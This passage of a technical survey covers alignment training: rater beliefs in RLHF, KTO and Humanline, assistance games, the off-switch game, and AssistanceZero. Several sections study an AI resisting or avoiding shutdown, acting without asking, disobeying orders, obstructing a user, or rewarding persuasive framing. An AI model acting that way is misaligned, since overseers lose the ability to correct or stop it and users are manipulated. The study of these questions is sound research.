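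Liang and colleagues' method replaces an assumption about raters' foresight with assumptions about how users act on advice and what happens when they do. If the simulated user ignores warnings that real people would follow, the assistant gets little reward for giving them. The assistant could also learn to recommend whatever the world model wrongly predicts will turn out well, a problem similar to overfitting to a simulated user. These assumptions are fairly safe for shopping, where a product either meets a stated requirement or does not. But the consequences of career or medical advice can take years to appear and depend on many later decisions. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture such cases.

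### What raters should expect of the assistant

A rater who sees everything can still be wrong about what the assistant can do next. For example, a rater might compare two plans for fixing a program, a complete rewrite and a small repair. The rewrite may be better if the assistant can finish it, and worse if it is likely to fail halfway through. The regret model of preferences assumes that raters judge each step as if perfect decisions will follow.

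*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) models a rater's preferences as depending on the decisions the rater expects from the assistant, rather than on perfect decisions. Suppose a safe action returns 0, while a risky one leads to a further choice between +10 and −10. A rater who assumes perfect decisions will prefer the risky action. But if the trained assistant makes the wrong choice 60% of the time, the risky action returns 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2 on average, and the rater's preference has made the assistant worse. A rater can also underestimate the assistant. If it would choose correctly 80% of the time, the risky action returns 6 on average, and a rater who prefers the safe action gives up that gain.

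Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief as the one that leads to the best policy after training. They also prove a limit on the damage when a rater's belief differs from the ideal for a single action in a single situation:

J ≥ J_best − δ/(1 − γ).

J is the trained policy's average return, J_best is the highest average return that any set of preferences over the same comparisons could produce, and δ is the difference between the rater's estimate of the action's value and the ideal one. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, if δ is 1 point, J is at most 10 points below J_best. The proof assumes that raters make no random errors and that the trained policy follows every preference.

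Raters should assume that the assistant will make perfect decisions if they can supply unlimited error-free preferences and the assistant can learn any policy. In simulations with more realistic limits, that assumption often led to worse results. Dandekar and colleagues also found in a study with human participants that simple prompts about an agent's abilities significantly changed people's preferences. A developer could therefore tell raters how capable to expect the assistant to be, but would have to predict its abilities after training on their answers and assume that raters understand the description and apply it consistently.

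## Putting human perception of gains, losses and probabilities into the loss

Showing raters how advice turned out, or telling them how capable an assistant is, brings their perceptions closer to the facts. A designer can instead accept the perceptions as they are and train the assistant to do well as judged by them. KTO and Humanline are attempts to do this with prospect theory. Both methods work well in tests, but it is much less certain that they work because they match human perception.

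### How people weigh a gamble

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, measured how 25 graduate students valued simple gambles. Over three one-hour sessions, each student chose between gambles and a range of sure amounts. The median student treated a 5% chance of winning $100 as worth $14, almost three times its average payout.

According to prospect theory, people compare each outcome with a reference point, such as what they have now, and see it as a gain or a loss. A value function then turns the size of the gain or loss z into perceived value:

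v(z) = z^0.88 for gains, v(z) = −2.25 · |z|^0.88 for losses.

The numbers 0.88 and 2.25 are the median estimates. With them, a gain of 100 feels like 57.5 and a loss of 100 feels like −129.5. This greater sensitivity to losses is called loss aversion. Because the exponent, 0.88, is below 1, each further unit matters less, so the step from 0 to 100 feels larger than the step from 100 to 200.

People also distort probabilities. A weighting function replaces the probability p with

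w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where the median γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 1% chance of a gain then weighs about 5.5%, a 1% chance of a loss about 4%, and a 99% chance of a gain only 91%. When a gamble has several possible gains, the function applies to the chance of doing at least that well. If someone has a 20% chance of winning 100 and a 60% chance of winning 50, the larger prize gets a weight of w(0.2) = 26% and the smaller one gets w(0.8) − w(0.2) = 35%. Extreme outcomes gain weight at the expense of moderate ones.

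Tversky and Kahneman found that this formula fits well for probabilities between 5% and 95%. Closer to zero, people may greatly overweight a chance or ignore it. The medians also hide a lot of variation. When students valued the same gambles again in a later session, their two sets of answers had an average correlation of only 0.55.

### From the value function to the KTO loss

To apply this theory to a language model, Ethayarajh and colleagues needed something to take the place of money. They used the log-ratio

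r = log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

which is 0 if training has not changed the probability of answer y, positive if the answer has become more likely and negative if it has become less likely. DPO uses the same log-ratio, multiplied by τ, in place of a reward.

KTO's reference point z₀ is based on the assumption that people judge an answer against everything the assistant might have written. The average log-ratio over those answers is KL(π ‖ π_ref). Computing it exactly would require generating many new answers, so KTO pairs each prompt in a small batch with an answer to a different prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero.

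The exponent in the original value function makes training numerically unstable. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the curve with the logistic function σ, which also flattens out in both directions. The perceived value of an answer is then

v = λ_D · σ(τ(r − z₀)) if the answer is labelled desirable,
v = λ_U · σ(τ(z₀ − r)) if it is labelled undesirable,

and the loss is the average of λ − v, where λ is the weight for that label. The parameter τ has the same position as in DPO, and here it determines how quickly perceived value levels off.

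Suppose τ = 0.1, z₀ = 2, both weights are 1, and an answer has a log-ratio of 12. If the answer is labelled desirable, its value is σ(1) = 0.73 and the loss is 0.27, and training raises the answer's probability. If it is labelled undesirable, its value is σ(−1) = 0.27 and the loss is 0.73, and training lowers the answer's probability.

The label alone determines the direction of this push, and the value function determines its strength, which is proportional to σ(1 − σ). The push is strongest when r equals z₀ and is less than 3% as strong at a log-ratio of 52. KTO therefore learns little from answers far from the reference point, which is useful if their labels are wrong but harmful if they are correct examples that are hard for the model to learn.

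When labels conflict, KTO raises the probability of an answer if

p · λ_D > (1 − p) · λ_U,

where p is the share of its labels that are desirable. With equal weights, the majority wins. With λ_U set to 2.25 times λ_D, as human loss aversion would suggest, an answer needs more than 69% desirable labels. The confident, wrong answer that 70% of raters chose in the first medicine example would still just pass. DPO stops once the reward gap matches the 70% split. The KTO loss has no such stopping point if z₀ stays fixed, although the push fades as the answer moves away from it.

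### How much of prospect theory is left

The curve, the reference point and the separate weights all have counterparts in the original theory. An important difference is that the outcome in KTO is a change in a text's probability, which no user sees, rather than something that happens to a person.

By default, good and bad answers both have a weight of 1, so there is no loss aversion. If the data contain unequal numbers of good and bad answers, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting the weights so that the total weight of the good answers is between 1 and 1.5 times that of the bad ones. A ratio above 1 is the reverse of loss aversion, though they suggest that bad answers might deserve more weight in tasks such as preventing toxic output. They also left out probability weighting, reasoning that people do not see a model's full distribution of answers. They acknowledge that people almost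 certainly do not value text the way they value monetary gambles.

The proof that DPO and clipped reinforcement learning are "human-aware" losses uses a broad definition. It requires a value function that never decreases and that compares an answer with a reference point, but it doesn't require loss aversion or any other feature measured in people. Meeting this definition is therefore weak evidence that a loss resembles human perception.

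### What makes KTO work

KTO nevertheless performed as well as DPO or better on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. In 214 comparisons for each model, human judges preferred the KTO model's answers to reference answers 72.9% of the time, compared with 62.1% for the DPO model's answers.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also changed one part of KTO at a time, using a model derived from Mistral-7B. The table gives some of the scores on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

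| Training method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO with only one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| KTO without a reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with a DPO-style curve | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO with a straight line as the value function | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO with good answers weighted half as much as bad ones | 47.0 | 30.5 |

The curve makes the largest difference. Most of KTO's advantage disappears with the DPO-style curve, in which an answer with a very bad score continues to influence training strongly. Prospect theory predicts a curve that flattens for both losses and gains, but a curve of this shape also limits the influence of wrong labels, so it could help even if it didn't match human perception.

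The weights are a better test because the psychological and engineering explanations imply different results for them. Weighting bad answers twice as much as good ones is close to the loss aversion that Tversky and Kahneman measured, but it lowered both scores in the table. It did slightly improve the score on a programming test, from 30.9 to 32.2, so the best weights depend on the task. If imitating human perception were the main reason for KTO's success, a human level of loss aversion should have helped more consistently.

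KTO is practical partly because it can use unpaired labels, but this doesn't fully explain its advantage. The version with one answer per prompt used half the data and still beat DPO on both tests. When the researchers discarded up to 90% of the good answers and raised λ_D to compensate, KTO still outperformed DPO. *MR-Align* (2025), which trains reasoning models to be more factual, uses KTO partly because it handles imbalances between good and bad answers well.

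Mathematicians can explain the loss without any psychology. *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (2025) shows that KTO estimates the total variation distance between the good and the bad answers, which measures how easily one can tell the two groups apart. With both weights at 1, and the average losses for the two groups added together, the lowest loss a model can reach is

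1 − TV(good, bad).

This is 1 if the groups are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. A model reduces the loss by learning which answers are more common among the good ones. The argument would also hold if the labels came from a measuring instrument instead of people.

Later comparisons also suggest that the form of the loss matters more than its origin. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) found that several variants of DPO are equivalent but that KTO does not reduce to any of them, so its different results do not need a psychological explanation. In tests on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) outperformed KTO using a loss with only one adjustable setting, and it attributes part of KTO's performance to having more settings to tune. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, explains the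 differences among these losses by their regularisation, shape and the kind of data they use.

Some developers now use loss aversion for technical reasons. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) makes a model respond more strongly to violating an instruction than to following one. It cites prospect theory, but the main benefit it describes is more stable training when all the answers to a prompt score almost the same.

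### Humanline and perceived probabilities

KTO leaves out the weighting function, which Liu and colleagues made the basis of Humanline. They started by comparing offline training, which uses a fixed set of answers, with online training, in which the assistant keeps writing new answers and a scorer rates them. Online training usually gives better results but takes much longer. They propose that it works better because it is closer to how people perceive what the assistant can do.

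Let ω be the probabilities that people perceive for the assistant's possible outcomes, and let Q be the distribution that supplies the training data. Liu and colleagues prove that

|U_ω − U_Q| ≤ V_max · √(2 · KL(ω ‖ Q)),

where U_ω and U_Q are the average perceived values under the two distributions and V_max is the largest absolute value of any outcome. If the training data resemble what people perceive, the data give a good estimate of perceived value. Liu and colleagues then argue that an assistant's own current answers come closest, since people's perceptions are a distortion of what the assistant really does. Answers from a better or worse model can be much further away.

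They say it is proved that on-policy sampling, meaning sampling from the current assistant, is superior. But the bound applies to data from any source, and the comparison between sources relies on curves for typical cases, so it can fail. Suppose an assistant gives an excellent answer 1% of the time and a good one otherwise. According to the weighting function for gains, people perceive the excellent answer as having a probability of 5.5%. Data from a better model that gives it 5% of the time would be closer to their perception than the assistant's own answers.

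The second part of the argument concerns clipping, a standard feature of reinforcement learning for language models. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the assistant writes several answers to a prompt, and each answer gets an advantage A, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation. Training then maximises, for each token,

min(q · A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

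where q is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the assistant wrote the answer. With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, nothing is gained by raising a token's probability more than 20% above its old value. With a negative advantage, nothing is gained by lowering it more than 20%. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method, uses the same rule, which its inventors introduced to keep training stable.

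Liu and colleagues noticed that a clipped token resembles a rejected sample. To imitate draws from people's perceived distribution, one can go through existing text and reject a token if

π(token) / π_ref(token) < M · B,

where M is an upper limit on the ratio and B is a random number from a Beta(γ, 1) distribution. The γ here is the parameter of the weighting function. This works token by token because a long answer has a tiny probability p, for which w(p) is approximately p^γ, and a power of a product is the product of the powers. Rejected tokens stay in the text but do not affect the update.

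Liu and colleagues derive ordinary clipping by adding a second test for ratios that are too high and letting both parameters of each Beta distribution vary. As the parameters grow without limit, B stops being random and the two tests become a fixed range, as in PPO and GRPO. But γ goes to infinity in this limit, while in the human model it lies between 0 and 1. Clipping and human probability weighting therefore belong to the same mathematical family, which is a much weaker claim than saying that clipping has the shape of a human bias.

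### The Humanline changes and their results

In practice, Humanline makes two changes to a loss such as DPO, KTO or GRPO. Every k steps, it replaces the reference model with the assistant as it was one step earlier. It also clips each token's log-ratio to a range, usually −1.5 to 1.5, before computing the loss. With that range, the loss treats each token as between 0.22 and 4.48 times as likely under the assistant as under the reference model.

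Liu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B-Instruct to follow instructions, using answers from other models for the offline runs. GPT-4.1 compared the trained models' answers with those of a stronger model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the trained models won, corrected for answer length, with the uncorrected percentage in brackets.

| Loss | Offline | Offline with Humanline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
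| KTO | 17.4 (14.1) | 22.2 (14.7) | 22.5 (19.5) |
| DPO | 18.1 (16.1) | 24.8 (20.2) | 25.0 (23.0) |
| GRPO | 15.5 (12.6) | 25.2 (18.1) | 25.1 (18.8) |

Automatic judges tend to favour long answers, so the results corrected for this are probably fairer than the uncorrected ones. After the correction, Humanline closed the gap between offline and online training for all three losses. Without the correction, online training stayed ahead, and KTO barely improved. A larger model, Gemma2-27B-Instruct, showed the same pattern with DPO. Offline training with Humanline scored 67.5% and online training 66.5% after the correction, compared with 61.4% and 74.2% before it.

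Offline GRPO with Humanline took about twice as long as ordinary offline GRPO, while online GRPO took more than 12 times as long. The claim that Humanline is over six times faster than online GRPO comes from this comparison. Large developers can generate new answers and train at the same time, which the online runs did not do, so the speedup could be smaller in practice.

The quality of the offline data still matters. Humanline gave significantly worse results with answers to which the starting model assigned very low probability. With the larger model, it matched online training only when the data came from the better of two sources.

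On mathematics problems, Humanline let a small model collect new answers 64 times less often and still solve 59.3% of the test problems, the same share as a model trained fully online. Liu and colleagues presented the work at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. According to Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human*, Ethayarajh reports that the developers of GLM-5, a Chinese coding model, used a related mixture of online and Humanline training.

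### Perception or stable training

The mathematics result is impressive, but it makes the perceptual explanation less convincing, because a program checks the answers and no human perception enters the reward. Liu and colleagues suggest that human biases may still help because the model reasons in human language. A simpler possibility is that Humanline makes old data safer to learn from, whatever the task.

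Their ablations are consistent with this. Most of the improvement on instructions came from updating the reference model, and without it the results were as bad as ordinary offline training. Clipping was needed to close the rest of the gap. Liu and colleagues justify the updates by saying that people's standards change as the assistant improves. But the updates also change the regularisation. A fixed reference keeps the assistant near its starting point, while one that follows a step behind mainly limits the size of each step, so the assistant can move far from that point over many steps. This helps if the reward is right, but weakens the protection that a strong penalty gives against an incorrect model of humans.

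The best update frequency also depended on the task. Updating at every step worked well for instruction following but made training collapse on mathematics, where the researchers had to wait 12 to 24 steps between updates. They attribute this to instability in the smaller model, and the difference has no obvious explanation in human perception.

Random clipping, which uses Beta distributions, is closer to the human weighting function than fixed clipping, but it did no better and was less stable. The fixed range is also very similar to the range of 0.25 to 4 that Ethayarajh and colleagues chose in 2024 for the ratios in an offline version of PPO, because it made training more stable.

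Clipping cannot explain the success of all online training either. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that clipping has no effect if the assistant writes new answers before every update, because the old and new probabilities are then equal and q is 1. Clipping can matter only when training reuses answers for several updates. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) describes CISPO, a successful method from the company MiniMax that caps the weight of a token's update but never rejects the token. Comparing CISPO with ordinary clipping in otherwise identical runs would help show whether rejection matters.

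The most direct test would measure how people perceive the probabilities of an assistant's answers, then check whether a loss fitted to those measurements beats one with a different curve. Liu and colleagues consider such measurements intractable for so many possible outputs, so they assumed that the weighting function for money also applies to text. A designer can still use KTO for thumbs-up data, or Humanline to save time, because the methods' test results do not depend on why they work. But those results are not evidence that the assistant now has an accurate model of its users. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) warns that methods based on a specific human model, including prospect theory, may fail to capture real preferences. Its example is a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Giving each answer a single score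 cannot represent these preferences.

### Felt value and considered value

Even a perfect model of perception would leave open whether the assistant should maximise felt value, which is how good an option seems to someone at the moment of choosing, including any distortions. An alternative is considered value, which is how good the option would seem to the same person after careful thought, with an accurate understanding of the odds.

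Suppose a user asks whether to take a medicine. It relieves a symptom in 99% of people, a benefit worth 10, but a side effect leaves the other 1% worse off by 300. Not taking the medicine changes nothing, so its value is 0. These values are invented, but Tversky and Kahneman's estimates can be used to calculate how good or bad taking the medicine would seem to people.

| How the user values outcomes and odds | Value of the medicine | Better answer |
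|---|---|---|
| Everything at face value | 9.9 − 3.0 = 6.9 | Take it |
| Human value function, true probabilities | 7.5 − 3.4 = 4.1 | Take it |
| Human value function without loss aversion, distorted probabilities | 6.9 − 6.0 = 0.9 | Take it |
| Human value function, distorted probabilities | 6.9 − 13.5 = −6.6 | Leave it |

The felt value in the last row is negative because loss aversion and the overweighting of the 1% risk act together. Removing either would change the recommendation. An assistant that maximised felt value would advise against a medicine that most users would probably want after thinking it over.

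A person's considered value may differ from the figure in the first row, because someone who understands the odds perfectly may still want to give extra weight to serious harm, as in the second row. We cannot use prospect theory to determine which of these distortions a person would keep on reflection, because Tversky and Kahneman offered it as "a descriptive, not a normative, theory". A designer who wants to remove some of them as errors needs a further assumption about people.

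KTO and Humanline apply their value and weighting functions to the probabilities of answers, so they do not carry out the calculation in the table or turn a 1% medical risk into a 4% one. Felt value affects training through the raters' labels. If raters judge the advice by how the risk feels, they will mark "take it" as undesirable, and KTO will make that answer less likely. KTO will make it more likely if they judge the advice after careful thought.

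Labels collected after the outcome have a different weakness, which is that a thumbs-down counts the same whether the harm is mild or catastrophic. If the medicine's side effect were so severe that its value was −2,000 for those who suffered it, the average value would be 9.9 − 20 = −10.1, but about 99% of users would still be happy and give a thumbs-up. Human-level loss aversion would not help, since it requires only 69% approval. A designer would have to record how bad each outcome was and weight it accordingly. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest something similar for feedback that comes as scores.

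An assistant can also raise felt value by changing the description. If it mentions only the relief, the user sees a sure gain of 10, which feels like 7.6 instead of −6.6. Tversky and Kahneman cite evidence that people's preferences often change when the same facts are presented as losses rather than gains, and that even a lifetime in a competitive environment does not reliably prevent this. Training on felt value therefore rewards persuasive framing as well as better advice.

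Finally, a 1% risk is below the range where the weighting function fits well. Some users will worry about the side effect far more than the table implies, and others will ignore it and take the medicine even when the possible harm is 2,000. Advice based on felt value can therefore be too cautious or too reckless, and a designer would have to measure how users respond to rare risks to know which.

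## Training an assistant to help a modelled user whose goal is hidden

An assistance game trains an assistant without preference labels, which are affected by the rater's feelings and mistakes at the time. The assistant and the user share one reward, which depends on a goal that only the user knows at the start. The assistant has to infer this goal from the user's actions while it is already helping. Training takes far more practice than real people could provide, so a model of human behaviour usually simulates the user. How this model behaves determines how the assistant interprets people and when it defers to them.

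### The game and the modelled user

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the game for a human and a robot. At each step, both choose an action and both receive the reward

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the situation, a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ stands for the human's goal. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value.

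In one example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 which only the human knows. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 50 of each kind or 90 of one kind. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that staples matter more and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the best pair of policies, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. The rules don't require the human to teach the robot, but the shared reward gives the human a reason to do so.

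Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a navigation task with 500 random rewards and found that a robot making this assumption still learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from ones that only maximised the demonstrator's own reward. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021), a review of how psychology could inform robotics, describes a similar result, in which a standard learning algorithm estimated rewards better when demonstrators were showing a task than when they were just doing it. But a designer can't count on people to teach in the way a model predicts, as Milli and Dragan showed by comparing literal and pedagogic robots.

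The navigation experiment also varied how close to optimal the robot expected the human to be. The robot did best when it expected a moderate amount of noise in the human's behaviour. It learned nothing if it expected random behaviour. If it expected perfection, many different rewards led to the same path, so the human could not show which one was right.

Finding the best pair of policies means choosing the human's policy as well as the robot's, and nobody can program the user. A designer can instead fix a human policy π_H and look for the assistant's best response to it. The assistant is then the only one with decisions left to make. The user becomes part of the environment, and the user's goal becomes a hidden part of its state. This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard form of a decision problem in which one agent acts without seeing everything that matters.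 After each action by the user, the probability of each goal changes according to Bayes' rule:

P(θ | history, a_H) ∝ π_H(a_H | s, θ) · P(θ | history).

The human model therefore both produces the user's behaviour in training and determines what the assistant infers from it.

POMDPs are hard to solve, and early assistance games were tiny. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduced the computation needed and removed the assumption that the human is rational. In the larger problems this made solvable, the human still taught and the robot still interpreted the behaviour as teaching.

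### Why asking and waiting pay

Suppose a user asks an assistant to shorten a report. Half of such users want a one-page summary, and the other half want a version that keeps every figure. The right version scores 10 and the wrong one 0, and asking a question subtracts 1 point for the user's time and patience. Guessing scores 5 on average. Asking scores 9 if the modelled user always answers correctly, so the assistant learns to ask without a separate reward for questions. If 95% of users wanted the summary, writing it without asking would score 9.5 on average, so the assistant would do that instead.

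The value of asking also depends on how accurately the modelled user answers. If users are equally likely to want either version and the answer is correct with probability a, asking is worth 10a − 1, which beats guessing only when a is above 0.6. An assistant trained with a modelled user too confused or careless to reach that accuracy will learn not to ask.

For the same reason, the assistant may do better to wait than to risk a mistake when the user's next action is likely to reveal the goal. Corrections also provide information. A user who deletes one table from the shortened report has probably revealed something about the other tables, so the assistant should reconsider those too.

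### Deferring to someone who makes mistakes

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) used the same framework to study when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can take an action immediately, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting immediately is worth 7 − 3 = 4 on average. A person who always decides correctly would allow only the good actions, so waiting would be worth 7. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth

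0.7 · (1 − e) · 10 − 0.3 · e · 10 = 7 − 10e.

Waiting is better only if e is below 0.3. More generally, if the action is good with probability p (and p is at least 0.5), acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and waiting is worth 10(p − e). The robot should wait if e is below 1 − p, that is, if the person is wrong less often than the robot would be acting alone.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting if the person errs 10% of the time | Waiting is better if the person errs less than |
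|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 4 | 6 | 30% |
| 0.90 | 8 | 8 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 8.5 | 5% |

A robot defers less to a person as it learns more about their goals, unless the person rarely makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise argues that robots defer less when they are too certain of what people want and know that people are irrational.

The robot bases its decision on the error rate in its human model. Suppose people err 10% of the time but the designer assumes 40%. With p = 0.7, the robot acts alone and earns 4 instead of 6, and it does harm in 30% of cases instead of 3%. If people err 40% of the time but the designer assumes 10%, the robot waits and earns 3 instead of 4. In this example, the robot loses less by overestimating people's reliability than by underestimating it.

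Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person is rational, the robot never gains by disabling its off switch. If it also thinks that the action could turn out either good or bad, it strictly prefers to wait. They then considered noisily rational people, who err less often when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance s², its incentive to wait is

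Δ = s² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of value U, and π′ is how steeply this probability rises with U. C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person's decision depends strongly on the action's value. The second term is the robot's expected loss if the person overruled it at random.

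A robot should sometimes have an incentive not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. A designer could make a robot defer more by making it less certain than its evidence warrants, but in their simulations this made the robot less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

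Their game also leaves out the demand on the person's attention. If each decision the person makes subtracts 1 point, waiting in the first example is worth 6 − 10e, and the limit on e falls from 0.3 to 0.2.

### When the robot's own model is wrong

The off-switch results assume that the robot's beliefs are sound. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines what happens when they are not. In its simulations, a person repeatedly orders a robot to take one of ten actions. The robot can obey, or it can infer the person's preferences from all the orders so far and do what seems best. With a correct model, a robot that infers preferences does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and better if the person is not perfectly rational. But it can do better only by sometimes disobeying.

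If the robot's model leaves out features that the person cares about, the robot obeys less often than it should and can do worse than a blindly obedient robot. If the model includes irrelevant extra features, the robot is more obedient and still outperforms a blindly obedient one. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

As in Skalse and Abate's analysis, a wrong β does not change the actions of a robot that picks the single set of preferences under which the orders are most probable. It can change the actions of a robot that averages over possible preferences using a prior. This second robot is optimal if its model is correct, but less robust than the first if the model is wrong.

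Milli and colleagues also proposed a way for the robot to check whether its model of the person's preferences is missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders. For each one, it estimates the person's preferences from that order alone and checks whether those preferences would lead it to take the ordered action. With the right features, they nearly always would. If they often would not, the robot keeps obeying. In simulations with missing features, a robot that used this check got more reward than one that skipped it, and it did no worse when the features were complete.

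In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) objected that a shutdown command should work even when the rest of the system is broken. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) In Carey's example, a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and a safe one is worth 1. One robot in ten has a programming error that makes it value the −50 outcome at +54. A faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders, including shutdown, because it rates both possible outcomes above 1. The −50 outcome therefore happens in at least 5% of all cases, which contributes −2.5 to the average. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95% of cases add at most 1.9, and the average is negative whatever the person does.

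Uncertainty about the goal gives no protection here because the faulty robot is uncertain among the wrong possibilities. Hard-wiring the robot to obey shutdown commands raises the achievable average to 0.9, but the robot will then avoid situations in which the switch works, if it can. The check by Milli and colleagues can fail too. Suppose a faulty robot cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. It will predict the person's orders perfectly, pass the check and then do the wrong thing indefinitely.

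Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, and thinks that an assistance game could include one. The objection limits the off-switch theorems but doesn't contradict them, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had left model errors for future work. In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Tom Everitt proved that an agent in an assistance game shuts down whenever an attentive person would want it to, provided that the agent can carry out the shutdown, that it knows the person's values, that it knows what the person has observed, and that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown. Few real assistants and users would meet all four conditions.

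Differences in knowledge cause trouble even when both models are correct and the person is rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) describes an assistant that has obtained code to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

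| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0, where running unknown code is worth −1 on average, and to agree on version 2.0. This gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant waits when it has new code but runs old code without asking, since the worst outcome of running old code is only −1. The best joint policy therefore has the assistant sometimes act without asking the user, even though they have exactly the same goal.

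The assistant can safely always defer to a user who has all of its information. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the user only some of the missing information can make the assistant defer less, and so can letting the two exchange short messages. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) studies a related case in which only the person knows the reward and only the AI knows the quality of the action it proposes.

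### Building houses with AssistanceZero

Most of these games have a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* introduced one with more than 10^400, set in the building game Minecraft. The goal is to build a house from a blueprint that only the user can see. The user and the assistant can both move around an 11 by 10 by 10 grid and place or break blocks. Both gain 1 point for each correct change and lose 1 for each incorrect one.

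The researchers first trained an assistant with PPO, and it learned to build almost nothing. Early in training, most of its blocks were wrong, so the clearest signal was that building loses points. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by stopping the user from building.

The method separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. A neural network reads the history of the game and produces four outputs: the probability of each type of block at every position in the finished house, a prediction of the user's next action, a set of promising actions for the assistant, and an estimate of future reward. Before the assistant acts, a tree search simulates many continuations of the game. In each, it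 tries an action, draws the user's response from the network's prediction, and calculates the average reward over the houses that the network considers possible.

After a round of play, training adjusts the network's predictions to match the actual blueprint and the user's actual moves. It also makes the network's suggested actions more like those the search chose. Because the blueprint is available during training, the network can learn to predict the goal by ordinary supervised learning. But it learns from the way the human model builds, so it will recognise a real person's goal only if the person builds in a similar way.

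An assistant trained with a fixed human model that imitated people built 27% of the house and reduced the user's actions from 200 to 158. The best PPO assistant built 7%.

### Eight models of a Minecraft player

The researchers compared eight models to choose a human model. Two were reward-based, trained with reinforcement learning to build the house efficiently. One used PPO with a bonus for randomness, which approximates noisy rationality, and the other used AlphaZero. Three more were trained to imitate recordings of five people building 18 houses. One used the sessions in which people built alone, one used the sessions with an expert helper, and one used both. The last three used piKL, which combines imitation with planning. The table compares the reward-based models with the imitation and piKL models trained on all the recordings.

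| Human model | Typical probability it gave to a person's actual next action | Share of house built after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-based (PPO) | 0.0005% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward-based (AlphaZero) | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 15% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning (piKL) | 14% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The probabilities come from the models' average loss when predicting the actions of people building alone. The PPO model's predictions were worse than a uniform guess over the game's roughly 20,000 possible actions. A house can be built in many reasonable orders, and training a model only to finish quickly doesn't favor the ones that people use. The model also doesn't pause or take detours, unlike people.

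The imitation models predicted single actions well but built whole houses too slowly, apparently because small errors accumulated. An odd move leads to a situation that was rare in the recordings, where the model's next prediction is less reliable, so another odd move becomes more likely.

piKL corrects this by giving the imitation model some ability to plan towards the goal. Its search repeatedly tries the action with the highest value of

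Q(a) + c · p(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)),

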